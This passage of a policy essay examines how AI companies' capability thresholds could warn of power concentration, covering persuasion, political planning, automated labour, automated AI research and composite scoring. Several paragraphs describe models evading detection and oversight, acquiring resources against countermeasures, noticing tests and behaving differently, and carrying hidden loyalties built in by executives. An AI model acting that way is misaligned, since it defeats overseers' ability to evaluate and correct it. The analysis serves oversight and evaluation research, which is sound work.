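But sharing the model doesn't make the contest equal. Karnofsky himself worried that such a model would make it easier to convert money or computing power into political power. At $74 per vote, a party with $100 million to spend could in theory change 1.35 million votes, and a party with $10 million could change only a tenth as many. Wide access would help a small party most if its rivals could previously afford far better human persuaders and AI removed that advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues see the same possibility for small charities and grassroots activists.

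They also describe a danger that would remain even if every party had equal access. A company that supplies persuasive AI to every party can decide which positions it will and won't argue for. Its model might make an excellent case for lower taxes and a poor one for breaking up AI companies, so the company would still influence the result. Evaluators could look for this by having the model argue both sides of many issues and comparing how far each side moved people's opinions. They would learn more about the supplier's power this way than from an average persuasion score, though they couldn't rule out a bias the company introduced after the test.

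### Thresholds that disappeared and appeared

OpenAI's original framework had a persuasion category. Its highest level, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model whose content could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems had to be solved by society as a whole. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on usage rules, investigations and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

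The blogger thezvi agreed that society would have to respond, but denied that this excused OpenAI. He argued that a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything would be dangerous however well society prepared, and that OpenAI would be the first to know it existed. He also objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a research category. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the wider update for its clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, criticised it.

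OpenAI had the stronger argument about the persuasion it could observe in 2025, which mostly came from customers running influence operations. Investigators can find those operations by looking at accounts, and a capability score adds little. But the critics are more convincing about the extreme level, because monitoring can't contain a model that can persuade the monitors, and a company that has stopped testing for that ability may not notice that its models are close to having it. OpenAI could have kept only the extreme level and handled everything below it through its usage rules.

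Persuasion has since partly returned as harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026. But it is the only one whose probability and severity OpenAI doesn't yet estimate. It also still has no levels, so OpenAI doesn't have to do anything when a model reaches a given degree of persuasive skill. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model with its thresholds for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

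Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for the level (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The level remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, which marks it as exploratory. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in conversations with people about high-stakes matters, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow.

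This definition covers some of what a power-seeker might want, such as a chatbot that turns millions of voters against the courts. But it concerns only people who interact with the model, so it may not cover a model that secretly tells a president how to win over each member of his party, since those members may never talk to it.

The safeguards leave a larger gap. Google DeepMind requires measures against misuse only when it deploys a model externally, and it says background checks and access restrictions already deal adequately with misuse by insiders. It recommends only moderately strict protection for the weights, because manipulation would cause harm slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable if many people have the model, but society may not know it needs a defence if only the developer's management has it.

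Under its framework, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when judging whether a release is safe. This comparison is also useful for assessing power concentration. If public models are already as persuasive as the new one, releasing it adds little risk of misuse and gives no one an exclusive advantage. The company could make the same comparison for an internal model and treat a large lead over public models as a reason for more oversight.

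*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies in which Google DeepMind measured manipulation by AI models, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate participants who were making simulated investment decisions or choosing dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. A single persuasion score could therefore be misleading, since a model's results on investments would be weak evidence of how it would perform on elections. King adds that the laboratory results don't necessarily predict how people behave in real life.

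King also distinguishes manipulation, which exploits people's weaknesses, from rational persuasion, which gives them facts and helps them act in their own interest. The distinction is sensible for protecting users but matters less for power concentration. The AI in the debating experiments won largely by providing more information. A party with exclusive access to an equally fast and always accurate model could win repeated elections without manipulating anyone by this definition. Voters might be better informed about everything the party chose to mention but hear very little about what it left out.

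### What strategic planning would involve

Planning is harder to define than persuasion. Suppose a president wants to stay in office after his term ends. He needs a legal route, perhaps an emergency power or a favorable reading of the constitution. He also needs the support of party leaders, judges and generals, each of whom wants something and can change sides. His opponents will respond to his moves over a year or more. A model that could help him would have to be good at finding a legal route, keeping his allies together and anticipating his opponents' responses.

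Finding weak points in the law is probably the easiest part to test. Evaluators could write a constitution for a fictional country, plant several loopholes in it and count how many the model finds. Real constitutions would make a poorer test because the model's training data describes their famous flaws, such as the emergency powers in Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution. Someone would still have to persuade a court to accept a loophole the model found. The skill is also useful for defence, since a parliament could use the same model to find flaws in its emergency laws and repair them, provided the governing party didn't block the repairs.

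A test of coalition building would have to last long enough for allies to betray one another. Keeping six partners together when each could gain by leaving is much harder than getting a good price from one partner. The model would have to decide whom to trust, what to promise and which promises it could safely break. Evaluators would also have to give the partners private information, since real politicians rarely know what their allies have agreed with others.

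The opponents must also be able to learn, because they are most of the difficulty in politics. A plan can look brilliant because its author assumed that nobody would react. If the opponents follow a fixed script, the model can do well by working out the script. The cyber simulations described earlier had a similar weakness, because nobody was defending the networks.

### Tests of parts of the skill

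Several familiar kinds of exercise measure something relevant, but each leaves out much of what a bid for power requires.

| Exercise | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| War game | Decisions in a crisis against an active opponent | Whether real officers would obey |
| Negotiation | The terms a model gets from a partner | Keeping allies over months of changing interests |
| Forecasting | How accurately a model predicts events | How people react to the model's own moves |
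| Simulated business | Consistent decisions over a long period | Opponents with courts, police or soldiers |

High scores on all four would be better evidence than a high score on one, but they still wouldn't show that the model could combine the skills. A company can recover from a month of losses, but a plotter whom the police discover may not get a second attempt. A forecaster also gets credit for saying that an event has a 70 percent chance, without having to decide what to do if it doesn't happen, as a planner must.

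Karnofsky considered planning and coordination as a possible tripwire but left it off his main list. He was mostly concerned about AI systems that might work together on large operations and evade human control. He noted that tests of long research and engineering projects already measure some of these abilities. Such projects require a model to follow a plan through many steps and cope with surprises, but they don't involve opponents who are trying to stop the plan.

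The companies' frameworks also cover planning as part of the risk that AI will escape control. At the highest level of OpenAI's scale for loss of control, a model outperforms leading experts on complex projects, avoids detection while carrying out detailed plans, and can acquire resources "against active countermeasures". These abilities are close to those of a good conspirator. Google DeepMind has a lower threshold for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight so well that the company cannot rule out that they would seriously undermine human control.

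A model that reached OpenAI's highest level would probably also make a formidable political adviser. However, safeguards against loss of control mainly check for disobedience. A model advising a president could pass every such check, because it would be doing exactly what he asked. Neither company mentions planning to gain political power in its thresholds.

### Why a test of political planning is hard to build

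An evaluator who gives a model's political plan to a real party may have to wait years to see whether it works, and by then the model will be obsolete. A good result could also be luck. If a model's advice raised the chance that a bid for power succeeds from 10 to 15 percent, researchers would need about 700 attempts with the advice and another 700 without it to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Forethought counts only a little over 200 successful coups in the six decades after 1950.

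If AI models played all the roles, researchers could simulate thousands of bids for power in a fictional country in a week. But the results would show how AI models behave when they play generals and judges, and real generals may be more loyal, more frightened or more stubborn. Human players would be more realistic, but their cost would limit the number of games. Researchers might sensibly use AI players to find the most effective strategies, then test only those with human players.

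The model may also detect that it is being tested. Thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. An invented republic with a contrived crisis is easy to recognise as an exercise. A model that suspects a test might refuse to plot even though it would help a real president do so, or it might plot readily because it treats the scenario as a game.

Success also depends on who receives the advice. An interior minister who commands the police might need only to know which judge to approach first, while a shopkeeper with the same adviser would still have almost no chance. Suppose the model raises the minister's chance of taking power from 20 to 30 percent and the shopkeeper's from one in a million to one in 100,000. The shopkeeper's chance grows tenfold, but the minister poses the greater risk. An average over both roles would conceal this, so evaluators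 would have to report results for each position separately. They might find that a modestly capable model is dangerous only when people in a few positions use it.

The hardest problem is that lawful politics also depends on persuasion and strategic planning. Campaign managers plan how to gain power: they build coalitions, look for favourable rules and try to anticipate their opponents. If a model crossed a threshold for this kind of planning and its developer made it refuse to help with it, every candidate would lose a useful source of advice. Incumbents might lose least, because they already have large staffs and may have access to an unrestricted version.

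A developer often can't tell from a single request whether its political purpose is legitimate. A minister who asks for a legal way to replace the members of an electoral commission may want to rig the next vote or to remove corrupt members. The legal analysis would be much the same in either case. To tell the difference, the developer would need to know about the country, the commission and the minister, and it may know nothing about any of them.

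Evaluators could instead test what happens after the plan succeeds by letting the winner govern a simulated country for several years and then holding another election. If the opposition can still campaign, go to court and win, the model has helped with ordinary politics. Otherwise, it has helped the winner entrench himself, even if every step was legal. Evaluators could repeat the test with the better model advising the opposition to see whether equal or superior advice would have prevented the entrenchment. The result would depend on the simulated country's constitution as well as on the model, so a government that wanted to know its own risk would have to run the test with its own laws.

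## Automated labour and automated AI research as indicators

Hacking, persuasion and planning help a would-be ruler defeat or win over the people whose cooperation he needs. Automated labour could let him do without many of them, so it may matter more than the other three. AI companies have no threshold for labour in general, but the leading ones have a threshold for AI research, the work they most want to automate.

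### Why labour may matter most

Forethought describes a popular president who announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch. He demands that they put his directives first and do little to check whether his orders are legal. The press objects and officials resign in protest. Resignations normally slow a government down, because permits and investigations need staff. But this president replaces his staff with loyal AI systems, and the courts, under pressure from him, allow it. The resignations may even have helped him, since the officials who left were probably the most likely to refuse an illegal order.

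In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect that automating key state functions could eventually reduce the human support needed to seize or consolidate power. Merely competent AI workers could have this effect. For example, a president who wants to investigate every donor to the opposition would get much more use from thousands of competent tax inspectors who won't refuse than from one genius. A threshold set at the level of top human experts could therefore be reached too late to warn of this risk.

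Partial automation is harder to judge. Suppose a ministry cuts its staff from 10,000 to 100 because AI can do everything except a few sensitive tasks. Each remaining official has more power to obstruct an illegal order, since nobody else can do the work. But a minister can vet, pay and watch 100 people far more easily than 10,000. Whether the ministry is easier to abuse depends on who the 100 are and what they can block. Evaluators could learn that from the ministry's organisation chart, but not by testing the AI.

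### How many workers one company could have

Forethought estimates the size of an AI workforce with a short calculation:

equivalent human workers = (available computing power ÷ computing power per AI worker) × (hours an AI works ÷ hours a human works)

A year has 8,760 hours, and the average American works about 1,800 of them, so an AI that runs continuously works almost as many hours as five people. Forethought's diagram of the calculation shows a leading company running 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system in 2030, the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers.

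The estimate assumes that each copy needs no more computing power than a human brain does for the same work, and that it thinks at human speed. It also assumes that the company can spend all of this computing power on AI workers and has enough work for them. The table starts from the lower figure in the diagram and makes each assumption ten times less favourable.

| Assumption changed | Copies | Equivalent workers |
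|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| The company has a tenth of the computing power | 100 million | 500 million |
| Each copy needs ten times as much computing power | 100 million | 500 million |
| Each copy works a tenth of the time | 1 billion | 500 million |
| All three | 10 million | 5 million |

An error of this size is quite possible, because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a brain. Forethought uses a ten-thousandfold range, from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion operations per second. Its notes therefore give a range of 5 million to 50 billion workers, which is much wider than the range in its diagram. The diagram's figures hold only if matching a brain takes no more than about 100 trillion operations per second, which is near the low end of Forethought's computing range.

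Chan and colleagues base their estimate on the running costs of current AI systems rather than on a comparison with the brain. They calculate that if AI reached expert level in AI research at similar running costs, one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading developers now employ thousands.

The number of AI workers depends heavily on the share of computing power they get. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) projects between 60,000 and 400 million digital minds by 2030 in its intermediate scenarios, and assumes that only 0.01 to 0.1 percent of computing power goes to them. It counts minds rather than employees, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Forethought's. If Forethought's company used only 0.1 percent of its computing power for AI workers, it would have a million copies instead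 of a billion.

Whether these differences matter depends on what the AI workers would do. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide, according to a study that Forethought cites. A company with 50 billion AI workers could therefore direct far more labour to weapons research than the world does now. That claim would be much less secure if the company had only 5 million, but 5 million would still be more than enough to do the desk work of a country's 2 million civil servants. There would thus be reason to worry about AI replacing the civil service even if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

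The calculation also leaves out physical work. A government needs police officers and soldiers as well as clerks, and AI can't replace police officers and soldiers without robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task, and someone would have to build millions of them.

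### What a test of the model measures

Evaluators can give a model a worker's tasks, check whether it completes them, and record how much computing power it uses. That would give them one term of the calculation, the computing power per AI worker. They can't learn from testing the model how many chips its owner has, what share will be used for this work, or how many hours the AI will run.

Evaluators can measure the computing cost of automated labour, but their measurements soon go out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, because hardware gets about 1.5 times better and software about three times more efficient. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A model that is far too expensive to replace a civil service when evaluators test it might become affordable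 before the next election.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a higher estimate. It combines a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency with a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power for running models, and concludes that the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow 25-fold in a year. If so, an estimate of the workforce that is ten times too high would be right about nine months later. With only the fourfold fall in costs, it would be right after about 20 months. If these trends continue, assuming a workforce one-tenth the size therefore delays the projected danger by less than two years.

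If the price of an AI lawyer falls far enough, however, opposition parties and small newspapers can afford one too. Falling costs concentrate power only if some people can't get the model, or if one actor can buy vastly more of its labour than others can.

The owner could also use the same computing power to run a tenth as many copies, each thinking ten times as fast. Forethought calculates that such a copy, working around the clock, would do 30 days of human thinking in a day. The number of copies matters more for replacing a civil service, but speed might matter more for reacting to a rebellion before its organisers have met.

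### The thresholds for automated research

Karnofsky chose automated AI research as a tripwire partly because it could stand in for automated research in other fields, which would pose many different risks. Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies understand their own work better than other people's. The threshold could therefore give early warning of automated labour, but a model that can do AI research may still be unable to do other work, such as running a police investigation.

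The three leading companies each have a threshold that refers to the pace of AI progress. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 wording with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts that Anterola and colleagues reproduce.

| Company and date | Pace that counts | Compared with | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double | The expected pace and the fastest sustained pace so far, both without much help from AI | Two years' progress in one |
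| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times as fast | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |

Of the three passages, only Anthropic's gives disruption of the global balance of power as a reason. The other two describe the acceleration without mentioning who would benefit from it. Anthropic chose AI research as the field to test because it suits current models' strengths and is easier to assess than weapons or robotics. It adds that faster AI progress could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly.

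Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as fitting two normal years of growth in the effective scale of training into one year, not as its researchers getting twice as much done. If computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and software becomes three times as efficient, the effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would then mean 81-fold growth in a year (nine times nine). Twice as much research might produce much less growth. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers pointed out that its earlier wording could mean either thing.

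The threshold has since become harder to cross. In April 2026, Anthropic compared the pace only with what it would expect without significant help from AI. The July version also requires the pace to be double the fastest Anthropic had observed over at least three generations of models without such help. The April version applied if continuing the trend "could lead" to further acceleration, and the July version applies only if this seems likely.

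A model can also reach Anthropic's threshold without any acceleration, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. That limit makes sense for a business, but a ruler might willingly pay six times as much for officials who never refuse an order. The condition also requires replacing everyone, so a company that had replaced 95 percent of its researchers wouldn't meet it, even though most of the people who might have reported an executive's misconduct would be gone.

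### Measuring the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues look for a test that all three companies should be able to accept. They propose that a model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to be at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

They reach this conclusion by comparing how much extra progress the companies' thresholds require. Under Anthropic's, a year at double speed produces two years' worth of progress, one year more than normal. Under OpenAI's, three months at five times the normal speed produces 15 months' worth, also one year more than normal. The two thresholds therefore require the same amount of extra progress, if OpenAI's "several months" means three and both companies start from the same normal pace. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit either.

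To apply the test, an evaluator first needs a measure of progress. Anterola and colleagues use a capability index, to which evaluators can add harder benchmarks as models improve. Next, the evaluator calculates the company's normal pace over a fixed earlier period. The period has to stay fixed because, if the baseline rose along with recent progress, a company that accelerated steadily might never appear to break its trend. Finally, the evaluator compares the company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

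rate of progress = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between their releases

A model crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the two releases are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the evaluator uses an earlier release for the comparison. Anterola and colleagues worked through the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

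| Models compared | Gain in points | Days apart | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. The last row also falls short, though it doesn't count because the models came out only two months apart. To cross the threshold, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 instead of 161.

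This was still a big acceleration. In 134 days, Anthropic gained about 10 points more than it would have at its normal pace, or about 60 percent of the extra year of progress that the companies' thresholds have in common. If it had kept up that pace for about three more months, it would have gained the rest without ever reaching five times its normal speed. A company that progressed at four times its normal speed for a year would gain three extra years of progress and still pass the test. That may be acceptable in a minimum standard, but it is a serious flaw in a warning about power concentration, because a company can also build up a lead at four times its normal speed.

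The test also can't show why progress sped up, since a company might have just bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks jumped too, and whether the company's use of computing power departed from its past trend. They add that faster progress may deserve extra safety measures whatever caused it. The same reasoning applies to power concentration, because a company that pulls far ahead by buying chips has as large an advantage as one that does so through automated research.

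The test is also limited because a new model's score reflects work that earlier models helped with, before the new one was available. By the time the score reveals an acceleration, the company can already use the new model to speed up its research further. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason for companies to accept the threshold, because it won't be triggered too easily. But it also means that the warning comes after a developer's lead has begun to grow.

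### How much research AI already does

Most figures on automated research come from the companies themselves. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, collect several. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure. Google says AI plays some part in almost all of its work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

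In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too was the company's own assessment, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The best-known independent measure comes from METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, but it considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anterola and colleagues rejected the measure for their own threshold because it was close to its ceiling by May 2026, with few tasks left that leading models couldn't do. The ceiling is a particular problem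 for thresholds on automated research, which concern projects that take people months.

AI can do a quarter of a company's research without making progress much faster. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 35 percent faster. For research to go five times as fast, people could do no more than a fifth of the work. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the real gain could be larger, but shortages of computing power for experiments could make it smaller. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which is consistent with AI doing a quarter of the research.

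Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a similar conclusion about the present. They model AI progress as feedback loops in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. A loop's strength is the product of the effects of its steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 percent improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5 percent, and that 1 percent more research output improves AI by 0.8 percent. The product is 0.4, so each round adds only 40 percent as much as the last, and the effect fades. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they seem to be getting stronger.

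Chan and colleagues focus more on what would happen after full automation. They use r, a measure of how fast the AI research workforce grows relative to the difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

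Several obstacles could prevent automated AI research from causing an explosion in AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues admit that the evidence is mixed on whether computing power would limit progress. If experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, improvements in software alone couldn't produce such an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. These doubts affect who would gain power. If computing power is the bottleneck, an advantage in chips could matter more than having the best automated researchers.

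### Whether faster research gives one company a lead

Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks on power work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. But faster research gives a company a decisive lead only if its rivals don't speed up as well.

Suppose two companies both gain 16 points a year on a capability index, and the leader is six months, or 8 points, ahead. The leader then automates its research and progresses five times as fast. How much its lead grows depends on when its rival can do the same.

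| When the rival automates its research | Gap six months later | Time the rival needs to close it |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 8 points | About 5 weeks |
| Six months later, when its own model is good enough | 40 points | 6 months |

If the rival can automate at the same time, perhaps because the leader sells access to its model, the gap in points stays the same and the rival needs much less time to close it. If the rival can't automate until it has built an equally good model, the gap grows fivefold. In both cases, the leader progresses at five times its normal speed and crosses the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, so crossing it doesn't show whether the whole industry is speeding up or one company is pulling ahead.

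The industry's overall pace is even less informative. Anterola and colleagues mention that an evaluator could take the baseline from the best models of all companies instead of one company's. But the industry's best score would rise at the same speed whether one company set every record or several took turns. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator would have to compare the companies' models, including unreleased ones.

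A lead also may not last. Chan and colleagues mention that the spread of capabilities or technology could help preserve checks on power. Diminishing returns could also help, because a follower has time to catch up if each further advance becomes much harder for the leader. The lead is most dangerous if the leader can use it before others catch up, for instance by breaking into rivals' systems or winning a government contract that shuts them out. Five months might be long enough for a cyberattack but too short to build an army of robots.

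Automated research could concentrate power even if every company kept pace with the others, because an executive could use it to build secret loyalties into later models or to produce a version without safeguards for himself. Forethought acknowledges that banning such work outright would be difficult, because auditors who study hidden loyalties have legitimate reasons to create them. It suggests that companies could log such requests for later review, or have AI refuse them unless several people approve. It would require more people to approve projects that use a lot of computing power, since these are more likely to produce loyalties that others can't detect.

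Anthropic's policy already requires its risk reports to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it never releases the model. This is a more useful trigger for reporting on power concentration risk than a test score, because it depends on how the company uses the model. But Anthropic decides for itself when its research has become fully autonomous.

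Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making all leading developers report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and how they divide spending between human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. The main purpose is to find out whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The spending figures would also help regulators estimate the parts of the workforce calculation that they can't get from testing a model. Regulators would still have to ask whose orders the AI researchers follow.

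## Combining several capabilities into one threshold

Someone trying to seize power would probably need more than one of the skills discussed so far, so a test of any single skill gives an incomplete warning. A composite threshold is meant to address this by combining scores from several domains into one test. How evaluators combine the scores can matter as much as the scores themselves.

### Five ways to combine scores

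Suppose evaluators rate a hypothetical model from 0 to 1 in four domains, and safeguards apply at 0.7. The model scores 0.9 in cyber, 0.6 in persuasion, 0.5 in strategy and 0.4 in labour.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Reaches 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every domain must pass | Lowest score | 0.40 | No |
| Any domain may pass | Highest score | 0.90 | Yes |
| Average with equal weights | Sum of the scores ÷ 4 | 0.60 | No |
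| Geometric mean | Fourth root of the scores multiplied together | 0.57 | No |

The fifth way is to ignore the four scores and use a general capability index.

A company with separate thresholds for hacking and biology already uses the "any" rule in effect, because it has to act when a model reaches either one. A composite threshold using this rule would therefore add little except new domains. If it had included OpenAI's cyber scale, it would also have stopped being informative by September 2026, because Astra reached the top of that scale.

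Averages are more flexible, but they depend on the weights. If cyber counts for half and the other three domains for a sixth each, the same model averages 0.70 and reaches the threshold. Evaluators can also change the weights by accident. If they split cyber into finding flaws and exploiting them, and the model gets 0.9 for both, the equal average rises from 0.60 to 0.66. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the same problem in its own index, where splitting a benchmark into two similar ones practically doubles its weight.

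A model that scored 0.6 in every domain would have the same average as the model in the table (0.60), but no outstanding skill. Its geometric mean would be slightly higher (0.60 compared with 0.57), because low scores pull a geometric mean down more than high scores raise it. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

An average also needs a common scale. A cyber score might be the share of a simulated attack that a model completes, while a persuasion score might be how much it changes people's opinions. Averaging them treats a gain of 0.1 in one as equal to a gain of 0.1 in the other, and nobody has shown that the two gains are equally useful for seizing power. The "every" and "any" rules need only a pass mark in each domain.

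### What each rule assumes about seizing power

The "any" rule makes sense if one outstanding skill is enough, as hacking might be against a fully automated army. The "every" rule makes sense if a plotter needs all four skills from the model. An average implies that skills can substitute for one another, so brilliant persuasion can make up for poor planning. The geometric mean allows some substitution, but nothing can make up for the complete absence of a skill.

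The Cyber Weapon Index, published by the American consultancy Booz Allen, is a simple average of two scores, one for finding flaws in real software and one for how far a model gets through a complete intrusion. A model with 80 points on one score and none on the other would get 40, the same as a model with 40 on both. The average may be a fair summary of cyber skill, but it is a poor guide to whether an attack would work. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that an attacker has to find a weakness and then exploit it.

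Anterola and colleagues allow for both alternatives and necessary steps in their model of a cyberattack. They call the chain of phases an AND gate, because the attacker has to complete every one. But the attacker can get into the network through either a phishing email or a software flaw, and one success is enough. They call this an OR gate:

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by software flaw)

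The same arithmetic applies to a coup. Suppose a plotter using an AI has a 30 percent chance of capturing the army's weapons by hacking and an independent 40 percent chance of winning over the generals. If either is enough, the plotter has a 58 percent chance of success. If the coup requires both, the chance is only 12 percent, even though the AI's hacking and persuasion abilities are the same.

A real bid for power could probably take any of several routes, each requiring more than one skill. Evaluators could give each route the model's lowest score among the skills it requires, and apply safeguards if any route scores 0.7 or higher.

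| Route | Skills required | Score now | Score if strategy improves to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking an automated army | Cyber and strategy | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Winning over officials and voters | Persuasion and strategy | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Replacing officials with AI | Labour and strategy | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under this rule, better strategic planning triggers the safeguards because it makes the model's hacking skill usable. The equal average would rise only to 0.65. The route-based rule seems the most sensible of those based on domain scores, but someone has to list the routes, and a plotter might find one that isn't on the list.

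Ordinary benchmarks provide a little statistical evidence on whether skills substitute for one another. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) models benchmark scores using four underlying skills. A version in which strong skills compensate for weak ones fitted the data. A version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once failed to converge, and a compromise between the two made worse predictions. But the data covered only 6 percent of the possible pairings of AI system and benchmark, so the failure may be due more to sparse data than to how the skills combine. Strong skills may also compensate less in a coup than on a benchmark, because one missing skill can get the plotter arrested.

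### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A general index removes the need to choose domains that seem relevant to a coup. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have scores on all of them, so the index relies on overlaps between the benchmarks different models have been tested on. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their scores on B make it possible to estimate how hard A is compared with C.

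The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts each score from three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores it has collected.

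The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A threshold of 160 would therefore need a separate argument about what a model at 160 can do. Still, the ranking doesn't seem to depend much on Epoch AI's choice of tests. *Messier* (2026) reports a similar ranking of 74 models from a different collection of tasks.

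The bigger problem for power concentration is which skills the index covers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups its benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, a list that doesn't include persuasion or political strategy. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index.

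In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated from the cyber index that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. A threshold based on the general index could miss a jump like this, because hacking hardly affects the general score. It might also miss a model trained specifically for persuasion or military planning, for the same reason. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

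### Whether one factor explains the scores

A general index could still give warning of skills it doesn't test if all of a model's abilities tend to rise together. On ordinary benchmarks, they mostly do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. (Another passage on the same page gives these two figures the other way round, but they are close either way.)

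Researchers have also estimated how much of the variation between models a single underlying factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and two other analyses give quite different answers:

- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the share at 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
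- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half, using a version of the much broader data behind its index.

The share is lower where there are more benchmarks, though the methods also differ. This is a reason to be cautious about extending the result to skills very different from those tested by a mathematics exam, such as holding a coalition together.

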